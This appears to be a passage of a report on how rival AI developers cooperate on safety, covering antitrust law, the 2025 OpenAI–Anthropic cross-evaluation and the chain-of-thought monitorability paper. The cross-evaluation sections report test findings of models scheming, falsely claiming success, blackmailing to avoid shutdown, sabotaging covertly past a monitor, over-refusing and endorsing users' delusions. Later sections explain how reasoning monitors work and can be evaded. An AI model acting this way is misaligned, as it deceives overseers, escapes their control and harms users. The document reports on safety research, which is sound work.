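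Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but that a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration.

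The plans were for standards on testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. According to 李's Chinese summary of the same report, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, the working group had not decided whether the body would test models itself or who could join. Candidates for scientific adviser included Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who both signed joint papers described earlier, though the group had not yet approached everyone on its list. If the body sets rules for reporting incidents, companies might settle in advance some of what they now negotiate for each paper.

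Without government oversight, the body would lack an important part of FINRA's legal position. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA and approves its rules, and the Supreme Court has shielded some securities rules from antitrust claims because the SEC had the power to supervise them. Standards bodies without such a supervisor can face antitrust liability. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), people connected with one manufacturer had used a society's safety code to cast doubt on a competitor's product, and the Supreme Court held the society itself liable.

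The National Cooperative Research and Production Act can limit the damages a standards organisation pays, but only if the organisation is open, balances different interests and allows appeals. The Act does not limit the damages paid by the companies taking part. The planned body's membership rules would therefore matter legally as well as politically. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has already accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

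### Should Congress create a safe harbour?

A safe harbour is a rule that protects specified conduct from legal claims. In July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed one in the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. Their bill would let companies share information and assist each other on listed AI risks, including weapons development and the loss of human control. It would also let them coordinate delays in developing or releasing AI if they first notified the Justice Department in writing.

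A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing such a risk. The bill allows other purposes if they make up only an insubstantial part of the action. That limit could be a problem for joint research, since companies also publish it for credibility and publicity. The Justice Department could still seek a court order against conduct that was likely to increase the risks overall.

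The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, says companies must notify the department before "any coordinated action". The bill requires notice only for delays and other limits, and it keeps those notices from the public. Companies could therefore share safety results without telling the government. They could also agree to postpone a model without customers learning why.

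Supporters argue that uncertainty is harmful even when a court would eventually approve the cooperation. Lawfare points out that even the perception of possible enforcement can deter cautious companies. A Just Security article by people who advised the bill's sponsors adds that agency guidance would not bind private plaintiffs or stop claims under state law. It cites cybersecurity as a precedent. In 2014 the agencies stated that antitrust should not block legitimate sharing of information on cyber threats, but companies remained uncertain, and Congress passed an exemption the following year.

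Some opponents of an antitrust exemption want more safety cooperation but doubt that it needs one. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests, and points to several existing routes. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance or faster review letters. One said industries had long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another worried that letting agencies trade competition for safety would encourage them to do the same for whatever social goal was in fashion.

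Others distrust the companies asking for an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity in seeking both regulation and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. But a senior US official quoted in Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them.

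Most of these objections concern a coordinated slowdown, which is also what existing law restricts most. Joint research raises a smaller problem that clear agency guidance might solve, because a plaintiff would struggle to show that a published safety test had caused a loss. The bill covers both, which makes the less controversial protection for joint research harder to pass. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, but the companies had no such protection when Gold wrote in September.

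### Has competition law changed a joint paper?

No company or authority is known to have said publicly that competition law changed a joint safety paper. Meserole's testimony comes closest, but it concerns conversations about distillation. According to Felstead, Anthropic told a US government agency in 2024 that companies needed guidance on which kinds of safety coordination were lawful, but it didn't name a paper that the uncertainty had affected. Just Security says that in off-the-record meetings, employees of leading developers often blame their lawyers' antitrust worries, but this is also too general to link to any particular cut from a paper.

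This silence is weak evidence that the law has had no effect. Companies seldom publish their lawyers' advice, and a project that lawyers stop early never becomes a paper. But a company that would rather not share can also use antitrust as an excuse, and Just Security concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation too. Both kinds of law would often justify the same cut. If a reviewer removes the score of an unreleased model, that protects a trade secret and avoids a competition problem, and the researchers who wrote the paper may never learn which was the reason.

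## How did OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models in 2025, and what was left out?

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. They avoided most of these legal difficulties by testing only models that each had already released. Their two reports describe the models' behaviour in detail, but outsiders know very little about how the companies decided what the reports could include.

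### From agreement to publication

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in early summer 2025 to run their in-house safety tests on each other's models. Neither has published the agreement, so outsiders don't know whether it was a formal contract. Anthropic ran its tests in June and early July, while OpenAI says only that the work took place that summer.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer directly, whereas o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before answering. The Claude models can work either way, and OpenAI usually tested them with reasoning switched on.

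Both companies relaxed some safeguards that operate outside the model, because these can hide how the model behaves. Suppose a filter blocks 95 of every 100 harmful requests, and the model refuses three of the five that get through. A tester would see two harmful answers in 100, although the model complied with 40% of the requests that reached it. OpenAI doesn't say which safeguards the companies relaxed. This omission is easy to defend, because a full list might help attackers.

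Neither company needed access to the other's training data or model files. OpenAI ran all its tests of Claude over a public API, the interface through which customers' software uses a model. This made the exercise much easier to approve than a joint experiment on training would have been.

Both reports came out on 27 August 2025. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) describes the publication as simultaneous, and Anthropic calls the two sets of tests "simultaneous alignment assessments". Anthropic finished its testing about seven weeks before publication. The companies have not explained how they used that time, though analysis, writing and each company's internal publication review could easily have filled it. Both were also launching new models in early August.

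### OpenAI's tests of Claude

OpenAI used its existing tests with few changes. It started with the instruction hierarchy, the order in which a model should prioritize conflicting instructions. A business that builds a product on a model gives the model standing instructions in a "system message", which should normally override later user requests. In one test, the system message contained a password that the model had to keep secret. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 scored a perfect 1.000. On a harder version, the Claude models matched or slightly beat OpenAI's best reasoning models.

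Claude also did slightly better than o3 in longer conversations where a user pushed the model to break its instructions. But human testers had written these conversations to exploit weaknesses in particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI replayed them to Claude. They may not exploit Claude's weaknesses as well, so the test probably favoured Claude, as OpenAI acknowledges. The test also counted some good behaviour as failure. In one conversation, the system message told the model to speak only in poems, and the user then described what seemed to be a life-threatening allergic reaction. Every model dropped the poetry and gave direct advice.

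The next tests covered jailbreaks, attempts to make a model give help that it should refuse. OpenAI asked each model 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations each, for roughly 1,200 attempts. An automatic grader rated how harmful each answer was, and the main score was the average safety of the worst 10% of answers. This makes the score very sensitive to the grader's mistakes. If a model resisted every attempt but the grader wrongly marked 5% of its answers as complete failures, those answers would make up half of the worst 10%. The model would score 0.5 instead of 1, even though its average over all attempts would be 0.95.

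Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored somewhat lower than o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read many of the answers marked as failures and concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap. The grader tended to misjudge answers that redirected a request instead of bluntly refusing it, and Claude gave more of these. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly weaker than the reasoning models, even after allowing for such errors.

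Reasoning did not always help. In another test, the model acted as a maths tutor who had to guide a student without giving away the answer, while the user tried to talk it into revealing the answer. Sonnet 4 without reasoning did much better than Opus 4 with reasoning.

In the hallucination tests, which measured how often models make up facts, Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, the figure that looks worst for Claude. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each refused about a third of the short factual questions on history. On music, Opus 4 refused 62% and Sonnet 4 81%. When they answered questions about music and entertainment, Opus 4 was right half the time and Sonnet 4 a quarter of the time.

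OpenAI's models answered far more often than Anthropic's, so they gave more right answers and more wrong ones. On the short questions, OpenAI found that the ratio of right to wrong answers was roughly the same for o3 and the two Claude models. Suppose two models each face 100 questions and are right half the time when they answer. The first answers 30 and gets 15 right, and the second answers all 100 and gets 50 right. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right answer does good, the first model scores 15 − 30 = −15 and the second scores 50 − 100 = −50. If the user can easily check the answers and ignore the bad ones, the second model is more useful. The test doesn't show which company made the better choice, because that depends on how much harm a mistake does to the user.

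OpenAI also ran these tests without web browsing. It reports that models do extremely well on such questions when they can look things up, so the results are weak evidence of how often users of either product encountered made-up facts.

The last group of tests concerned scheming, meaning deceptive behaviour in pursuit of a goal. OpenAI had designed 13 scenarios with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. In one, the testers gave the model an impossible programming task and checked whether it falsely reported success. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times per model and averaged the rates of scheming.

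Such an average can hide large differences. For example, a model that always schemes in one scenario and never in the other 12 averages about 8%, and so does a model that schemes 8% of the time in all 13. OpenAI therefore also counted the scenarios in which each model's rate was zero, below 5% and below 50%. The counts would be 12, 12 and 12 for the first model and 0, 0 and 13 for the second.

The results showed almost no difference between the companies. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates, while Opus 4 with reasoning on and o4-mini did poorly. OpenAI had developed nearly all the scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models, so this comparison may also have favoured Claude.

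OpenAI published extracts from the chains of thought of both companies' models. It observed that o3 usually wrote openly that it was going to lie, while Opus 4 tended to avoid such language even when it deceived. This would make o3 easier to monitor. But outside users of the Claude 4 models normally saw only a summary when the reasoning was long, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it saw the full text, so the summarising might account for some of the difference.

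### Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models

Anthropic relied much more on automation. According to an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, AI agents built on Claude generated thousands of simulated interactions with the models, many of them long and set in unusual circumstances. Another agent carried out 50 open-ended investigations of each model, at about 100 turns per investigation. Anthropic's researchers also built fictional scenarios by hand in which a model could blackmail someone, leak documents or deny a person medical care.

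This approach can find behaviour that nobody thought to write a test for, but it produces far too much text for people to read. Claude models therefore did much of the summarising and scoring, including for Claude's own behaviour, and might have been lenient towards answers that resembled their own. Any such bias was not strong enough to put Anthropic's models first, since o3 came out better aligned than Opus 4 in most respects.

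The most serious finding was that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with harmful projects, including drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. The three models often complied with little persuasion.

Every model showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. Some, most often Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, came to endorse the delusions of simulated users who seemed mentally unwell. Every model sometimes reported its simulated employer's crimes to outsiders, Opus 4 slightly more often than the rest. All of them would also attempt blackmail to avoid being shut down when given a clear opportunity and a strong incentive.

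Anthropic also used SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete an ordinary task and a secret harmful one without a monitor noticing. The Claude models succeeded more often, but mostly because they were better at long tasks in general. After allowing for that, o4-mini was relatively good at sabotage. (According to VentureBeat, both companies used this test, but OpenAI doesn't mention it in its report.)

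Anthropic also tested for excessive caution. In extreme edge cases, o3 refused inappropriately about 4% of the time, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. In OpenAI's tests, Claude refused far more often than o3, but those tests measured refusals of factual questions that a model might get wrong. Either company could therefore cite accurate figures to describe its rival's model as the one that refuses too much.

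The results for o4-mini are perhaps the best argument for developers testing each other's models. It was about as robust as o3 in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, but among the models most willing to help with misuse in Anthropic's tests. OpenAI had chosen its 60 questions to cover areas that its own policies prohibit, and its models had presumably trained on similar material. Anthropic used long simulated conversations, some of them under permissive instructions. Both results may be right, but a reader of OpenAI's tests alone would have thought o4-mini safer than it was.

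Anthropic's descriptions of o4-mini also seem to vary. Engadget understood from Anthropic's review that o3 and o4-mini were in line with Claude, but VentureBeat quotes Anthropic grouping o4-mini with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as models that "often looked somewhat more concerning than either Claude model". Someone who saw only the first description would have missed one of the main findings about a model that millions of people were using.

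### What the tests left out

Most of the gaps the companies explained came from timing or technical differences between their products. Some gaps in the table were a company's choice.

| What was missing | Whose tests | Explanation | Kind of omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | Both | Came out after the tests | Timing |
| o3-pro, a version of o3 that uses more computing power | Anthropic's | Did not work with the interface that Anthropic's tools support best | Technical |
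| Full use of tests in which the tester writes the start of the model's reply | Anthropic's | OpenAI's interface does not offer this to outsiders | Technical, though OpenAI controls the interface |
| Developer messages, in the main comparisons | OpenAI's | Claude has no equivalent | Technical |
| A strict ranking of the models | Both | Each company had better access to its own models and knew them better | Mostly technical |
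| Web browsing in the hallucination tests | OpenAI's | Browsing makes the questions almost trivial | Choice |
| The likelihood of harm in real use | Both | The tests measured what models might attempt | Choice |
| Unreleased models | Both | None given | Choice |
| The terms of the agreement | Both | None given | Choice |

The tests did not include GPT-5 or Opus 4.1. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up For Research On Hallucinations, Jailbreaking* reports that the companies finished testing before those models came out in early August. They could have delayed the reports by a few weeks to include both, but other models might have come out by then. When companies release models every few months, a careful joint study will usually describe models that they have already begun to replace.

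Much of Anthropic's testing used a text format that did not follow OpenAI's recommendations for its interface, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. OpenAI could perhaps have given Anthropic access, for the exercise, to the feature needed for the tests in which someone other than the model writes the start of its reply. It is unknown whether Anthropic asked for this.

OpenAI's models accept instructions from software developers in a separate developer message as well as in the system message. OpenAI left developer messages out of its main comparisons because Claude has nothing similar. This made the comparisons fair, but it could make OpenAI's models look worse than they are. In the maths-tutor test, OpenAI also reported results with developer messages included, which raised o3's score above 0.98 and GPT-4.1's above 0.75. Reporting both sets of results seems reasonable,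 since customers can use developer messages in real products and OpenAI explained what it had done.

More importantly, each company chose which tests to run, and neither is known to have listed any that it ran and then dropped. Only Anthropic tested sycophancy, and OpenAI did most of the hallucination testing. Most findings therefore had no second set of results to check them against. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that no single team could explore all the useful ideas for such tests. That is a good reason to divide the work, but dividing it means that readers have to trust each company's selection.

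The reports also explain little of why the models behaved as they did. For example, Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning switched on, but OpenAI could not tell through an API whether something in the model's training caused this. Finding out would have required Anthropic to disclose how it trained the model. Because the companies studied only behaviour, they avoided having to approve that kind of disclosure, which is the hardest part of clearance.

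### How each company presented its own models

OpenAI used the report partly to promote GPT-5, which Anthropic had not tested. The report mentioned GPT-5 seven times and credited it with improvements in sycophancy, hallucination and resistance to misuse, and with progress on tests like the maths tutor. Those claims may well be true, but they came from OpenAI's own testing, and readers could easily mistake them for findings of the joint exercise. OpenAI never mentioned Claude Opus 4.1, which had come out at about the same time, so its report presented only OpenAI's models as having successors that fixed their faults.

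OpenAI also described the most damaging result more mildly than Anthropic did. Anthropic had found that some OpenAI models would assist with biological weapons and terrorist attacks. OpenAI wrote that these tests "broadly align with our own efforts to reduce disallowed content", and gave hate speech and illicit advice as its examples. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would not have guessed what Anthropic had found, and many people read only one report or a news story based on it. OpenAI did link to Anthropic's report and advise people to read both, so it was not hiding the finding.

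Anthropic seems to have been more willing to criticise its own products. It ranked a rival's model above Opus 4 and called Opus 4 one of the most sycophantic models and the one most prone to whistleblowing. However, its most alarming results concerned OpenAI's models, which made it easier to praise o3. Anthropic said it was not acutely concerned about high-stakes sabotage or loss of control with any of the models, but was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy with all of them except o3.

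Both companies also included points in the other's favour. OpenAI explained that its grader had treated Claude unfairly, and Anthropic acknowledged that its tools might have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Careful researchers would do this anyway, but it is also what one would expect if each company had let the other comment on a draft.

### Did either company approve the other's report?

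The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged drafts, accepted corrections or gave each other a right to object. OpenAI doesn't mention any of this, and neither do press accounts of Anthropic's report.

OpenAI's report, dated the same day as Anthropic's, has a section on what OpenAI learned from Anthropic's tests of its models. In it, OpenAI names groups of those tests, such as "Spirituality & Gratitude" and "Bizarre Behavior", and responds to several of the findings. Unless OpenAI added this section later, its staff must have seen Anthropic's results, and quite possibly a draft, before publication. It is less clear whether Anthropic saw OpenAI's results in advance.

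A company can see a draft without having the right to approve it. OpenAI and Anthropic could have agreed only to warn each other of what was coming, so that neither learned of a bad result from a journalist. They could have let each other correct factual errors, such as a tester's use of the wrong settings. Or each could have had the right to remove passages from the other's report or block it altogether. These arrangements give the tested company very different amounts of power, but OpenAI could have published the same kind of response under any of them.

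The misuse finding makes a strong veto less likely. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to remove the statement that its models would help plan terrorist attacks, but the statement was published. OpenAI may have had no right to remove it, or may have chosen not to use that right. The second would be to OpenAI's credit, especially since Google DeepMind's reviewers reportedly blocked a paper about ChatGPT's weaknesses for fear of seeming hostile. But outsiders can't tell from the published finding whether Anthropic softened a sentence or dropped an example elsewhere in the draft at OpenAI's request.

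A short note in each report could have settled most of this by stating whether the tested company saw the text in advance, what changes it requested and whether the authors agreed to them. The note would have revealed no trade secrets and would have made the reports more convincing, particularly where they were favourable.

### The dispute over access to Claude

Between the tests and the reports, Anthropic cut off another team at OpenAI from Claude. It announced this on 1 August 2025, shortly before OpenAI launched GPT-5. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) recounts that Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, ahead of the launch. Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty called this "a direct violation of our terms of service".

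The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, based on reporting by WIRED, reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with OpenAI's own models. The comparisons covered coding, creative writing, and how the models handled requests involving child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation, so at least part of this work was a kind of safety testing.

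The clause behind the dispute, in Anthropic's commercial terms, bars customers from using the service "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic expressly approves. Customers also may not reverse engineer or duplicate the service. This is the version of the terms archived by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms of service. Anthropic uses the same wording in its terms for schools.

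Hannah Wong, OpenAI's chief communications officer, defended the company by saying it was industry standard to evaluate other companies' systems to "benchmark progress and improve safety". She called Anthropic's decision disappointing but said OpenAI respected it, and pointed out that Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's API.

Both positions are plausible because the same test can serve as safety research or help build a competing product. Suppose OpenAI gives 1,000 dangerous requests to Claude and to a draft of GPT-5, and finds that Claude refuses 980 and the draft refuses 900. Publishing the comparison would be safety research, but if OpenAI's engineers then retrain the draft until it also refuses 980, they have used Claude to improve a competing product. The public would benefit from a safer GPT-5, but the term has no exception for safety improvements. It is harder to say whether a comparison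 counts as "building", and the companies are not known to have taken that question to court.

Anthropic said it would keep allowing API access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Crouse understood this to include OpenAI, but The Decoder reported that Anthropic had not made clear whether OpenAI would still qualify. Anthropic had already been wary of supplying OpenAI in June, when it withdrew most of Windsurf's access. OpenAI was reportedly planning to buy Windsurf, a coding company. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, cited limited computing capacity and said it would be odd "for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

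The dispute did not stop the two reports, which came out less than four weeks later. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, told TechCrunch that the two matters were unrelated. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said he would like OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access to Claude. The two safety teams evidently kept working together while their employers argued in public, but the testing was finished by August. If Anthropic had withdrawn the access in June, it might have been much harder to keep the dispute separate from the research.

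The contract term may also explain why a cross-evaluation needs an agreement. Without one, OpenAI could have bought access to Claude like any other customer, but it would have had to send large numbers of harmful requests with all the safeguards in place and risk losing its account. Anthropic's permission removed that risk and let OpenAI test Claude with weaker filters.

### Have they done it again?

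As of early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic do not seem to have published another cross-evaluation. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September that the companies had almost agreed to a new round.

华尔街见闻's short Chinese summary of that report, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives some of the proposed terms. Earlier in 2026, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement to search each other's models for vulnerabilities and possible dangers. Each would have had API access to models the other was already selling, but not to unreleased ones. Both would have promised not to retain the other's data from the tests.

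These terms look like a response to the problems of 2025, though the negotiators have not said so publicly. OpenAI would find it harder to train a competing model on Claude's answers if it could not keep them. But a strict promise not to keep them would make publication difficult. OpenAI's 2025 report printed long extracts from Claude's answers and reasoning, which let readers judge whether the model had behaved badly. Researchers also need to keep such records in case someone disputes a result. An agreement would have to specify which records the tester could keep, for how long, and who could approve their release. The published terms don't cover this, or whether the companies planned to publish the results.

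It is also unclear how the talks ended. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, writes that the deal quietly fell through after reaching the contract stage, and treats this as a sign that voluntary safety agreements are weak in general. According to the Chinese summary's headline, the companies are still in talks, but its text describes discussions from earlier in the year. Neither company is known to have given a reason for stopping. One failed negotiation is weak evidence that voluntary agreements can't work, particularly since the same two companies had made one work the year before.

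Other cooperation continued in the meantime, apparently on the planned standards body. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in September that this cooperation had been going on for several weeks. Neither that article nor Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) mentions a new round of tests.

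Companies can also do some of this testing without an agreement. After the 2025 exercise, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that uses AI agents to create test situations for other models, much as Anthropic's automated audits had done. OpenAI can run it on its own models, and universities can use it too. OpenAI had said that more standardised tools would make future exercises easier. A company using a shared tool doesn't need a rival's lawyers to approve each use, but the rival would still have to agree to switch off its filters.

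## How do researchers from rival companies publish a position paper together?

A position paper needs no access to a rival's models, so companies have much less to approve than in a cross-evaluation. The main example is *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published in July 2025, in which Korbak and colleagues urged developers to keep their models' written reasoning readable. Little is public about how the companies cleared it. Its later history is much better documented, because several of its authors argued in public about a model OpenAI released in September 2026, whose reasoning was harder to monitor.

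### Authors, endorsers and employers

Neither lead author worked for an AI developer at the time. Tomek Korbak was at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mikita Balesni was at Apollo Research. In his talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) said that he and Balesni wrote the paper with advice from Bowen Baker of OpenAI, Vlad Mikulik of Anthropic and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind. The title page lists the three advisers as senior authors.

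Each of the three main rivals had a senior researcher involved with the draft, but the two people who wrote it worked for none of these companies. This probably made agreement easier, since no company had to start from a competitor's text, but that is an inference from the author list.

The paper has 41 authors, and 24 of them worked for five competing developers: 11 at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic, and one each at Meta and Amazon. Another six were at the UK institute. The remaining 11 came from non-profits, universities and smaller companies.

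The paper also lists four "expert endorsers", who support it but did not write it: Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Samuel Bowman of Anthropic. Five of Bowman's colleagues signed the paper as authors, but the disclaimer in its footnote means that neither their authorship nor his endorsement committed Anthropic to anything.

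News coverage blurred this distinction. A VentureBeat headline said the companies themselves had sounded the alarm. The article also quoted a post by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author, who wrote that the faithfulness of the chain of thought had "significantly influenced the design of our reasoning models". A chief scientist who describes his company's products comes close to speaking for the company, but Pachocki was explaining past design choices and promised nothing about future ones.

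### Why hard problems leave a written trace

The argument starts with the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A Transformer passes information up through a stack of layers, and a result from a high layer can get back to a lower one only if the model writes it as text and reads it again. Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each can do one step of a calculation. A problem that needs 1,000 steps in a row then takes at least ten passes through the stack, and the model has to write something between passes. Dangerous projects that need long planning should therefore leave a trace in the chain of thought.

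A model's reasoning trace is useful only if people can understand it. Korbak and colleagues argue that models tend to use words as people do because they learn from human writing, though a model could in principle give words private meanings. Models also often reason in writing when they don't need to, which helps a monitor, and some have written "Let's hack" before cheating. But a model could lose this habit or learn to suppress it.

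An earlier Anthropic study seems to undermine the argument. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used hints about the right answer that researchers had slipped into questions, it mentioned them only 25% of the time, according to VentureBeat. Four of the five Anthropic employees who signed the position paper had worked on that study. Korbak replies that such experiments use tasks a model can do without writing anything, where the reasoning may be only for show. The paper's case rests mainly on harder tasks. The paper also concedes that some harmful acts need little reasoning, and that a harmless-looking chain of thought does not prove that a model is safe.

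### Reading the paper as a cleared document

Some of the recommendations are much more demanding than others. Two of the requests in the table involve publishing something in a system card, the safety document that a developer releases with a model.

| Request to developers | Strength | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Develop standard tests of monitorability | "Should" | Other researchers should help |
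| Publish results, methods and limitations in system cards | "Should" | Once credible tests exist, unless they prove to have no safety value for the developer's use |
| Take monitorability into account when training and releasing models | "Should consider" | Alongside other evaluations |
| Decide whether to use a design without monitorable reasoning | "Might consider" | Document the decision in the system card if the model is released |
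| Return to an earlier version if training damages monitorability | "Might prefer" | None |
| Show users the chain of thought | No recommendation | Could push developers to make it look harmless |

The paper does not forbid developers from doing anything. One of its examples allows a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a dramatic improvement in alignment.

The paper contains no unpublished company data. It reports no new experiments, its examples come from published studies, and its one diagram shows a generic Transformer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published its own study on the subject between March and July 2025, so each had already cleared its evidence. Five of the six OpenAI authors had worked on OpenAI's study.

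The authors warn that penalizing long chains of thought might make a model leave important steps out of its written reasoning, but they don't say whether any of their employers uses such a penalty, though some of them presumably knew. Including that detail would have added capability insight to the paper and given every company's reviewers a reason to object.

Each "consider" may be a concession to a company's lawyers, but the authors also give a scientific reason for their caution. Supervising a model's reasoning directly might make the model safer, and a firm rule against it could block useful research. The lack of a recommendation on showing users the chain of thought also has two possible explanations. Companies have a commercial reason to hide it, since competitors can train their own models on it, but the authors also have a sensible worry that public exposure would lead developers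 to tidy up the reasoning. We can't tell from the published text which consideration decided the wording.

Participants have revealed little about the negotiation. Baker wrote that researchers at many institutions "came to consensus around this important direction", and Korbak's talk describes who wrote the paper and who advised on it, but not who approved it. The Stanford AI Lab, in a history of the idea, found it unusual for a 41-author research agenda to appear only four months after the first paper to use the term "CoT monitoring". The Lab suspects the agenda grew out of informal conversations in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, but says "we may never know the true story".

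The short interval suggests that clearance was fairly quick. If drafting began after that first paper, Google DeepMind can't have held the text for the six months it can reportedly impose on strategic papers about generative AI. A text without company secrets would be a likely candidate for faster clearance, though nobody has confirmed that this one received it.

### From recommendations to company practice

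Five months later, OpenAI followed the recommendation to develop tests. Its paper *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced the evaluations that OpenAI used to study how training affects monitorability. In April 2026 OpenAI released most of the datasets and the code for computing the score, so other developers could run many of the same tests without asking OpenAI for anything. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the release in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, which Baker and Pachocki co-authored.

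The closest thing to collective company backing came in January 2026 from the Frontier Model Forum, to which all five developers belong. Its issue brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites the position paper and recommends industry norms. On model design, Korbak and colleagues had written only that developers might consider whether to use a less monitorable design, whereas the Forum advises that, "all else equal", developers prefer designs that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, until other methods give similar insight. The Forum adds that other considerations may override its recommendations.

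OpenAI also disclosed that, in some cases, the AI systems that graded a model's work during training had accidentally graded its chain of thought too, which is one of the pressures that the position paper warns about. OpenAI analysed the consequences and let outsiders comment. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with the company's analysis. Redwood is a non-profit that studies how to control unsafe AI, and two of its staff had signed the position paper.

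### The 2026 audit of company disclosures

Davies and Bearman (2026) made a more systematic check in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They listed 21 things a developer could disclose and scored each from 1 to 5 on five criteria: how informative it was, whether there was a good way to measure it, whether outsiders could verify it, how easily a developer could collect it, and how likely developers were to agree to report it. About ten researchers, some of them at leading developers, commented on the scores. Davies and Bearman then chose indicators for five conditions that monitoring depends on, and compared these indicators with what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026.

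| Indicator | What it shows | Score out of 25 | Disclosure by each of the three companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Whether qualified outsiders can read the raw reasoning and check that the model needs it | 22 for access, 17 for architecture | Partial |
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the reasoning | 18 | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer | 19 to 20, for three tests | Partial |
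| Detection | How much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor | 19 | Partial |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor works when it can read the reasoning | 16 | Full |

All three companies received the same marks, so the audit can't show which is the most open. A partial mark can cover different things, such as a test in a single area or a result that was published in a research paper but left out of any system card. Davies and Bearman conclude that at least one developer has reported every indicator, so reporting all five is feasible. This is true only if partial disclosure counts, since uplift is the only indicator any company disclosed in full.

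Even the full disclosures are hard to compare, because each company measures uplift in its own way. Uplift also depends on how good the company's action-only monitor is, meaning the one that sees a model's actions but not its reasoning. Suppose that monitor catches 50 of 100 harmful acts, and one that also reads the reasoning catches 80, for an uplift of 30. If a better action-only monitor later catches 75, the uplift falls to 5, although the reasoning is as readable as before. Davies and Bearman therefore want companies to report the results for each kind of monitor separately.

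The researchers acknowledge that their method has limits. They defined only the top and bottom of each scale and assigned the scores themselves, without independent raters. More importantly, they worked from what companies had chosen to publish, so they recommend repeating the audit with evaluators who work inside the companies or have similar access.

They also left out disclosure of training pressure on the chain of thought, which other developers might find especially useful. This disclosure got the top mark for informativeness, and they describe such pressure as the best-documented cause of hidden reasoning. But it scored only 12 overall, because outsiders can't verify it and companies consider it highly sensitive. A developer could satisfy all five indicators by reporting that its model had become harder to monitor, without saying which training choice was responsible.

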